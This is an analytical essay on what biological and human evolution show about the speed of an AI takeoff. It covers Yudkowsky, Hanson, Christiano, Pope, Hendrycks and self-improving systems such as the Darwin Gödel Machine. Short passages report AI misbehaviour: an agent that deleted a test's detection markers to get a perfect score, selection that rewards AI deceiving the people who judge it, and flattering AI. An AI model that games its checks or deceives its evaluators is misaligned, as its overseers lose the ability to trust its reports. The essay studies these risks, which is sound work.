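In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection produced brains, but brains did not make selection work any better. A cat learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned disappears when it dies. Human knowledge accumulates through language, but the brains that produce it have barely changed. Selection and human brains both produced better results over time while staying nearly the same themselves. AI systems that design AI systems would also change the process that produces them.

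The Price equation, a basic result in evolutionary theory, makes this difference precise. It gives the change in the average of any trait z from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z of offspring − z of parent)

Here f is an individual's fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and it is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The other term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

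If the trait is fitness itself and there are no mutations, offspring have the same fitness as their parents. The equation then reduces to Fisher's fundamental theorem, under which average fitness rises by Var(f)/f̄ per generation. Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half 1.1. The average is 1.05, the variance is 0.0025, and fitness rises by about 0.0024 in a generation. As the fitter half takes over, the variance shrinks to zero and improvement stops. New mutations restore the variation, but most are harmful, so in biology the difference between offspring and parents usually lowers average fitness.

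In the feedback loop that Good described, that difference drives progress. Suppose z is capability and a company runs only identical AI systems, each of which designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. The systems don't vary, so the covariance is zero, but average capability still rises by 10% per generation. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require natural selection, and the speed of selection doesn't limit it.

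Letting AI systems design their successors does not guarantee progress. Harris models AI evolution as a branching tree of programs. Each program determines the probabilities of its possible successors, and people decide how much computing power each program gets. In the simplest case, every program has only one possible successor. Each successor could be worse than its parent, so fitness could fall towards zero.

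The success of a program's whole line of descendants is what counts in the long run. Suppose one line's fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5, while another's is always 1.2. After ten generations, the first line is back at its original size and the second has grown about sixfold, even though the first grew faster at the start.

Harris proves that fitness reaches the highest attainable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. The chance of a faithful copy prevents a good design from being lost. But the theorem describes only where the process ends up, so we cannot use it to determine how fast a takeoff would be.

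### Kurzweil's single curve

The same distinction is behind Yudkowsky's objection to treating biology and technology as one process. He divides the history of life into periods, each dominated by its own method of producing better designs. Within a period, improvements can build on one another and speed up without a change of method. When the method changes, the old rate of improvement is no longer a reliable guide. Yudkowsky would plot the improvement in designs against the work that went into them, rather than against time. An AI that improved itself would apply its new abilities to further design work, so progress over time could change dramatically even if the relationship between work and improvement stayed the same.

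Kurzweil's law already includes acceleration, so it does not lead him to expect AI to progress at the speed of evolution. Yudkowsky disagrees with him about whether a smooth curve can pass through such changes in method. Hanson's growth modes are closer to Yudkowsky's periods in this respect, because the growth rate is much higher after each transition.

Yudkowsky dramatised the problem in a 2008 dialogue, *Surprised by Brains*, which he and Hanson reprint in their book. Two observers have watched life up to the appearance of early humans, and they argue about what brains with language might achieve. The sceptic supposes that brains could be 50% faster than natural selection, in which case they would take eight billion years to catch up. He points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without achieving anything comparable, and that a hand axe is far less impressive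 than a dividing cell. The believer predicts complex machines within centuries. He later guesses that a billion years from now brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade, which he considers bold but which is far too conservative.

The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue reasons like people who use evolution as a guide to the pace of AI. The dialogue shows well that a long and consistent record can mislead when a new kind of designer appears. But Yudkowsky wrote both parts knowing the outcome. A believer who had made the same predictions about the first animals with brains would have been wrong for hundreds of millions of years, so the dialogue does not help readers recognise when such a change is about to happen.

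In his reply, Hanson also argued that early humans pulled ahead because useful genes could not pass from them to other species, whereas people copy each other's inventions. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to the others. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems might share improvements among themselves, but people could not install a better algorithm in their own brains. This explains how humans could fall behind AI systems as a group, but not why one AI would leave all the others behind. Quick copying is therefore a reason to expect both fast progress and several competitors sharing it.

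### Whether evolution improved its own workings

Natural selection did occasionally change how it worked, and the evolution of sex is an important example. In a species without sex, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals are in competing lines of descent, and one is usually lost. Sexual reproduction can combine both in a single descendant, so more useful mutations can spread at once.

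Yudkowsky counts sex, cells and DNA as exceptions to his rule, and notes that biologists organise the history of life around such events. But he thinks they were very rare and, as ideas, very simple. A good programmer might think of combining designs at random within ten minutes of starting on the problem.

Sex also made one of selection's limitations worse. It reshuffles genes in every generation, so a rare A and a rare B seldom stay together for long. This is part of the reason B can't spread until A is common.

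Selection therefore did sometimes improve itself, but the argument only needs it to have done so rarely. These exceptions support the idea that evolution speeds up when its own mechanism improves. However, there are only a few of them, and Yudkowsky doesn't measure how much they sped evolution up.

### AI methods that resemble selection

The contrast between blind evolution and engineers with foresight is also less clear in practice, because nobody designs a modern AI system part by part. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, would affect its error, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce that error.

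Gradient descent has no foresight, so it cannot make a network worse for a while in order to reach a better design later. But unlike natural selection, it doesn't depend on lucky mutations, because it calculates the direction in which to change the weights. It also adjusts billions of weights to one another at the same time, so it largely avoids the long wait for dependent changes to spread one by one.

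Researchers also use trial and error to choose the network's design and training method, as the NanoGPT contestants did. Yudkowsky anticipated something like this in 2013, when he wrote that early AIs would probably be better at looking ahead than natural selection but worse than human engineers.

Some recent systems use evolutionary search explicitly. One is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. A user provides a program and an automatic test that scores it. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of earlier versions, selects some of the better ones and uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes. It then runs and scores the new versions and adds promising ones to the database. Because the models were trained on a lot of human code, the changes they propose are much better than random mutations.

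AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires. It also made one of the basic operations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so Gemini helped to speed up the training of Gemini, a kind of feedback that natural selection lacked. But the feedback was very weak. If every generation gained 1% in training speed this way, doubling the speed would take 70 generations.

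The Darwin Gödel Machine, also presented in May 2025 by researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, applies evolutionary search to the AI agent itself. It starts with one coding agent. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, and a language model examines the parent's failures and suggests a change to its code. The new agent joins the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench collection, compared with 20% for the original. For comparison, a gene with a 3% advantage would on average go from one copy to about eleven in 80 generations.

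The archive partly makes up for the lack of foresight by keeping weaker agents as well as strong ones. Selecting only for the highest score could have discarded some of the best agent's ancestors, which scored lower than their own parents.

However, the agents improved only their tools and working methods, while the language model behind them stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that evolutionary search can be fast when an intelligent system proposes the changes, but it lacked the feedback loop that a fast takeoff requires, in which the system also improves its underlying model.

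These cases weaken Yudkowsky's point about foresight more than his point about feedback. AI research may always need a lot of blind search, which makes each step slower. But AI could still improve the search by proposing better changes or testing them more quickly.

Slow selection may also remain necessary as a check on faster methods. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems with two levels. The inner level is a planner or learning algorithm that improves quickly but may pursue the wrong target, and the outer level is a cruder process, such as death or bankruptcy, that acts slowly on real results. For example, managers can plan far better than a market can, but bankruptcy eliminates companies whose plans rest on a mistake. If self-improving AI systems also need such a check, the generation time must include the time it takes to find out whether a new system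 works in the real world.

### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks makes no claim that AI must develop slowly. He argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, none of which involves DNA:

- Individuals vary. Companies, armies and private users will want AI systems with different goals and abilities.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and AI systems can learn from the outputs of older ones.
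- Some variants spread more than others. People copy and buy more of the systems that they find useful.

Web browsers show how natural selection works outside biology. Early browsers could display only simple pages. Chrome attracted users with new features, while Internet Explorer lost users because it was slow and insecure. Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

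Hendrycks expects competition among AI systems to favour selfish ones, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at other people's expense, even if they have no selfish intentions. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it. As companies hand more decisions to AI, those that insist on careful supervision may fall behind.

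*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) likewise starts from the point that AI systems can become more common without intending to reproduce, as long as their behaviour helps them spread.

The main reply is that people choose which AI systems spread. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. They accept that AI systems can meet the minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that the more human intelligence guides the process, the less it resembles the evolution of wild animals, and the less reason there is to expect selfishness. Breeders can select for obedience and against aggression. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues similarly that selection favors useful AI, which tends to make it submissive and eager to please. This has its own dangers, since a flattering AI may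 confirm a user's unrealistic beliefs.

This reply applies Yudkowsky's point about foresight to Hendrycks's model. Designers who can look ahead can avoid traits that blind selection would favour. Boudry still takes the mechanism seriously. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures and works as well in computers as in living things. He considers this worry better founded than the more common one, that an intelligent AI would protect itself because it needs to survive to achieve almost any goal.

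The comparison with domestication works only if people can tell which systems are safe. A farmer can see whether a bull is aggressive, but an AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. In Harris's model, selection favours both ability and deception, because an AI receives resources in proportion to its genuine ability plus its success at deceiving the people who judge it. If one AI scores 10 for ability and 0 for deception, and another scores 8 and 4, the second gets 20% more resources. If its descendants keep that advantage, its line grows about sixfold relative to the other in ten generations.

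Harris suggests basing these decisions on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove one opportunity for deception, but the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that agents can cheat automatic tests too. Its developers tried to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

Mutual benefit between people and AI may not be enough to keep AI aligned with human interests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models people who reward helpful AI systems by repairing them or giving them more resources. Selection can favour helpful behaviour in this model, but only if the benefits are targeted accurately enough. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment with human interests, even when AI systems cannot restore themselves after a failure.

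It remains open whether competition will make AI selfish, but the answer has little bearing on whether progress will be exponential. Hendrycks does doubt one version of a fast takeoff, in which a single AI goes almost overnight from incompetence to mastery of everything. He considers this unlikely and expects many AI systems to improve side by side, because specialised systems with different users are already spreading. This is little evidence of how fast the systems will improve as a group.

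A takeoff confined to one AI would be a stronger objection to his model than the model is to such a takeoff, because a system that quickly left all its competitors behind would face little competition to shape it. If many systems took off together, shorter generations would speed up selection as well as research, and people would have less time to notice which traits were spreading.

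## Human evolution as evidence about takeoff

Yudkowsky rejects the speed of natural selection as a guide to the speed of AI progress, but one of his main arguments for an intelligence explosion comes from human evolution. These positions are consistent because he uses the history of life only as evidence of how hard each step towards human intelligence was compared with the steps before it.

Suppose a hiker spends three hours on the first half of a road and two hours on the second. The second half is probably not much steeper than the first, though we can't work out from her times how long a car would need. The second half could still be much harder for a car if it has a patch of mud that barely slows a hiker but stops a car.

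### From Australopithecus to Homo sapiens

Australopithecus was an upright-walking ape from which our genus, Homo, probably descends. Homo erectus came later and had a larger brain. If each advance in intelligence needed ten times as much selection as the one before, the step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens should have taken about ten times as long as the step from Australopithecus to Homo erectus. It took less time, so Yudkowsky concludes that the returns to selection did not fall steeply as brains improved.

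His dates are rough and only illustrative. The table compares them with the ages of the oldest fossils researchers usually assign to each group, about 4.2 million, 2 million and 300,000 years.

| Step | Yudkowsky's illustration | Oldest known fossils |
|---|---|---|
| Australopithecus to Homo erectus | 3.2 million years | 2.2 million years |
| Homo erectus to Homo sapiens | 1.8 million years | 1.7 million years |
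| Second step as a share of the first | 56% | 77% |

The fossil dates make the two intervals closer in length, but the later one is still shorter. New finds could shift these dates, though not by enough to make the later interval ten times as long as the earlier one.

A more serious problem is that the names mark convenient points in the fossil record, not equal gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts this but replies that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all suggest steady or slightly accelerating improvement. In *New report*, he treats the growth in brain size as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more worthwhile, presumably because the wiring had improved, rather than as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with size.

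Yudkowsky also points out that no other species came close to human intelligence. If returns had fallen steeply, our ancestors would have slowed down and others would have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees might have developed a simple protolanguage while our ancestors were still developing grammar. By contrast, millions of species are poisonous, and none is so far ahead that it has taken over the "poison niche". This evidence is weaker than the dates because we had a close competitor until recently, although it came from our own lineage. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out only about 40,000 years ago.

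### Stronger selection on brains

Time is a poor measure of selection on brains if that selection became stronger. Unlike scorpions, which may compete through armour, people compete largely through their brains, and the more our ancestors did with their brains, the more a better one helped them. Suppose this selection became a thousand times as strong once Homo erectus appeared. The last 1.8 million years would then include as much selection as 1.8 billion years at the old strength, which is longer than animals have existed. The returns to selection could therefore have collapsed even though the dates show no sign of it.

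Yudkowsky thinks selection probably did intensify, but he argues that this cannot hide a collapse, because stronger selection does little for a chain of changes in which each is useful only once the previous one is common. At 25 years a generation, 1.8 million years is 72,000 generations, so if each change takes 875 generations to spread, only about 80 can follow one another. His second reason is that human anatomy fits this limit, since our brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with a bigger prefrontal cortex and many small adjustments.

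The other reason is that mutations with very small benefits hardly ever spread. If the benefit of a typical new mutation had fallen tenfold, it would have been a tenth as likely to spread and would have taken ten times as long when it did, so evolution would have nearly stopped. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that if selection was very strong, people must be vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees, because small gains that were hard to achieve would not have kept evolution going.

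But this reasoning concerns benefits to fitness, and a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness. Yudkowsky allows for this in sexual selection, where everyone may want the cleverest mate and someone only slightly cleverer wins a disproportionate prize. Similarly, a person who is slightly better at forming alliances may end up leading the group. If our ancestors competed mainly with their brains, as he suggests, such prizes were probably common. An AI trying to design a better chip gets no such prize for a small improvement. The dates therefore make a steep fall in returns less likely but don't rule it out.

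### From selection to engineering

Yudkowsky applies the evidence to AI through his rule that no step should be harder for engineers than it was for natural selection. By itself, this upper limit on difficulty is too loose to be useful, because selection did an enormous amount of work. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, when the fastest supercomputer could perform 10^16. Engineers could skip much of this work, since a lot of selection was for things other than intelligence, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

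Comparing the steps with each other is more informative. Yudkowsky imagines engineers taking 80 years to build an AI at the level of Homo erectus and another 90 to reach the level of Homo sapiens. If natural selection spent 500 million years on the first stretch and 1.8 million on the second, engineers would, in the same proportion, need about three and a half months for the second. For it to take them 90 years, their speed advantage over natural selection would have to shrink about 300-fold just before human level.

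Yudkowsky calls human intelligence the icing on a cake of chimpanzee intelligence, because people and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure. He finds it hard to believe that engineers could build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee and then get stuck before reaching human intelligence.

However, the fossil record stops at Homo sapiens, and a fast takeoff concerns intelligence above the human level. Yudkowsky has to assume that improvement does not suddenly become much harder just above that level. This is an extrapolation, and he criticises others for extrapolating when they extend Moore's law. His is easier to defend, because there is no obvious reason for engineering to become harder at the human level. Selection may have stopped there for reasons that don't apply to computers, such as the extra energy and time to mature that a better brain can need.

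Even so, human evolution is at most evidence that the next stretch of progress should be no harder than the last. How long it takes still depends on who does the work and how quickly they can run experiments.

### Whether evolution changed its target

Many people draw a simpler lesson from the comparison with chimpanzees: a modest change to an AI system might greatly increase what it can do. Human brains are only three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar design, yet only humans build nuclear reactors.

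Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives another explanation for the jump, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Selection in chimpanzees favours whatever helps an individual leave offspring, and making technology or passing on knowledge contributes little to that. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at both, but selection would not have favoured those changes until circumstances changed. An ability can then improve very suddenly because selection had not favoured it before.

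AI developers constantly try to make their systems useful. If some simple change greatly increases usefulness, they should find it early, while their systems are still weak, and its effects should appear gradually. Christiano therefore thinks human evolution provides little evidence about whether AI will improve smoothly.

In a 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that the human case shows what is possible, regardless of what evolution selected for. Our ancestors' brains evolved to chip hand axes and outwit one another, but the same brains could later build spacecraft. Selection could not have added very many genes in the time available. He concluded that a small change in design can open up many fields at once, and that AI researchers could come across a similar change. He also doubted that a system with 95% of the technology must have even a tenth of the impact. The Wright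 brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, did not fly at a fifth of the speed of their successful aeroplane.

These replies show that a jump is possible, but Christiano's point is about when developers would find the change that causes it. If they find it while AI systems are still far below human level, the jump could happen without taking AI from subhuman to superhuman.

Other animals may lack advanced culture for reasons that have little to do with what evolution selected for. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives very rough probabilities for three explanations: 45% that selection did not directly favour cultural skills, 40% that those skills were not very useful to animals with weaker minds, and 15% that they were too complex to evolve in such animals. Only the first clearly supports Christiano's view.

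The usefulness of culture could rise abruptly even if the abilities behind it improve smoothly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of about 10 people before someone fails. At 95% it passes through about 20, and at 99% about 100. A slightly better memory can therefore let far more knowledge accumulate. A similar threshold in AI could produce a jump in usefulness even if developers had been aiming for usefulness throughout.

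Developers can also overlook things, as when AI researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised early versions in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers don't design modern networks in detail either, and training may reward skills that are easy to measure instead of those that matter most. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds that if a missed idea makes better use of computing power, discovering it later produces a bigger jump, because more computing power is available by then.

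*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make…*, a reply to that post, argues that such changes obviously existed, since humans evolved. The open question is whether people would fail to find the equivalent changes in AI. The original post assigns only about 30% confidence to people continually pursuing every simple but powerful improvement. But it treats the matter as speculative, and its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

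### Culture and the sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept its behaviour in line with human wishes stop working. People often cite human evolution as support. Natural selection produced human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than selection could add them. By analogy, training might produce something inside an AI that learns much faster than the training process itself.

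In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the human jump had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Most of what other animals learn is lost when they die, so genes carry nearly all the information that reaches the next generation. Human culture got around that bottleneck by letting people pass on what they learned.

His calculation estimates how much learning was being lost. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one change to the gene pool. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. The comparison is crude because a brain's adjustment and a genetic change are very different. But the conclusion can hold despite a large error, since culture would still be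 over a hundred times as fast if only one part in ten million survived.

AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. The best way they know to get ability from a given amount of computing power is to train one large model instead of millions of tiny ones, and they can use smaller models to choose its settings. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. To reproduce the conditions of human evolution, a developer would have to run billions of learning steps inside a model for each step of the outer training process, then delete the results and start again. Pope thinks this is a terrible way to build AI, even for someone who cares only about its abilities.

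This explanation would also weaken Yudkowsky's argument from the fossil dates, because tools and campfires reflect what people taught one another as well as how intelligent they were. If culture accounts for much of the gap, the gap shows less about the returns to better brains. Culture may also have provided a one-time gain that AI has already received, because language models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

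But culture probably isn't the whole explanation. Chimpanzees have some culture, and those that grow up without it reportedly struggle to survive in the wild. Something about human brains must have let us pass on much more culture than chimpanzees do, and our ancestors' brains kept growing long after the first stone tools. Pope accepts that individual brains improved, but thinks their abilities rose smoothly until culture could accumulate.

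Pope's claim that AI has no similar bottleneck is also open to challenge. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, but its weights usually stay the same, so most of that learning is lost when the conversation ends. This is closer than Pope's comparison suggests to the situation of an animal, whose learning is mostly lost when it dies. A company that found a reliable way to combine what millions of copies learn at work could keep a good deal of this learning. The gain would probably be much smaller than the one humans got from culture, because developers already save some of these results and train later models on them.

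Pope allows that AI systems could cause a fast takeoff by contributing to AI research or by gathering their own training data. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the jump in human abilities, and easier to study in advance because people can already experiment with weaker versions. A sudden gain in one field also need not extend to every other field, since people used science to widen their abilities by gathering new information about each subject.

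### Lucky planets and hard steps

The history of life may be biased evidence in another way, because every species that wonders how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme cases, one where intelligence evolves on most planets that have life and one where it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. Observers in both cases would find that evolution had produced them.

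Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, showed that if intelligence required several very unlikely steps, each step should have taken a similar time on the planets that completed them all, however much the steps differed in difficulty. Yudkowsky illustrates this with people who have five hours to pick five locks, one after another. The table shows the results when all five locks are equally hard.

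| Average time needed per lock | Chance of opening all five in time | Average time per lock among those who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 in 5,800 | about 50 minutes |
| 100 hours | 1 in 400 million | about 50 minutes |

A harder lock is less likely to open in any given minute, but its chance falls by nearly the same factor in every minute of the five hours, so successes become much rarer but happen at about the same times. In successful attempts, each of the five locks takes about a sixth of the total time on average, and about a sixth is left at the end. Someone who saw only the winners could not tell that the second set of locks was ten times as hard.

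The steps from lifeless chemistry to cells, and from simple cells to complex ones, could therefore have been extraordinarily unlikely even though they happened here. (They may also have been fairly easy but delayed until the environment was suitable.) The rule suggests that more recent steps were not so unlikely. If Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence required five hard steps, each would take about 900 million years on average. The chance that a particular hard step took less than 5 million years is about 0.5%, and the chance that it took less than 50 million years is about 4.5%. Yudkowsky concludes that the step from Australopithecus to Homo sapiens was too short to be a hard one. He thinks the same is probably true of the whole path from our mouse-like ancestors, which took about 50 million years.

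This assumes that the final step became possible only recently. The same lucky change could also have been possible in earlier animals but failed to occur for hundreds of millions of years. In a set of slides on the subject, Shulman lists as an open possibility that the hard step lies between animals as intelligent as chimpanzees, crows and octopuses and us. Crows and octopuses evolved their intelligence separately, from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm, so reaching their level seems fairly easy once an animal has a simple nervous system. They provide less evidence about how hard it is to get from that level to ours. Still, our ancestors' brains grew over more than two million years, which looks more like a series of ordinary improvements than a single accident.

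How much the selection effect should worry us depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from all possible observers. This favours theories on which many observers exist, and so the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen only from observers who actually exist, which gives no such general reassurance. Shulman and Bostrom find that the selection-effect objection loses all of its force on some assumptions and a moderate amount on others.

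A step that was hard for evolution might also be easy for engineers, as building wheels is. Yudkowsky expects that if a hard step did hold AI back, many different systems would get stuck at the same point, somewhere below the level of a mouse. The first system to get past it might then improve quickly, because the remaining steps to human level were easy for natural selection.

### What language models add

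In 2013 Yudkowsky pictured AI climbing a scale from bacteria through spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees to people. Language models did not follow this order, since they could write essays and computer programs before any robot could get around as well as a mouse. Developers have therefore reproduced many of the abilities that evolved last, in humans, without most of the older abilities that humans share with other animals.

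This makes the fossil dates less useful for forecasting, because they show how hard the last step to human intelligence was for animals that already had the earlier abilities. Yudkowsky anticipated the problem in a footnote. If AI matched Homo erectus and then took as long again to match us, he would conclude that engineers had copied the performance of Homo erectus without building anything like it, and that their method did not extend to the things only people can do. In 2021 he similarly described language models as memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns and not generalising far beyond their training data. Language models have since learned to complete much longer tasks, but they still do much better on work that a computer can check.

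Christiano's expectation that weaker AI would be useful fits the record so far. AI companies' revenue has grown quickly, and AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, although people still lead most of the company's research. No jump in AI capability has yet resembled the gap between people and chimpanzees, which have almost no technology. Yudkowsky can answer that AI has not yet acquired the deeper kind of generality he has in mind, and the record does not rule out a later threshold.

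Recent progress also supports Pope's view that AI development has no bottleneck as severe as the one culture removed. Around 2024, time horizons began doubling only about twice as fast as before, whereas Pope estimates that culture was 100,000 times as fast as genes.

Christiano has since come to expect much faster progress as AI takes over AI research, but as Pope points out, human evolution contains no example of that feedback loop.
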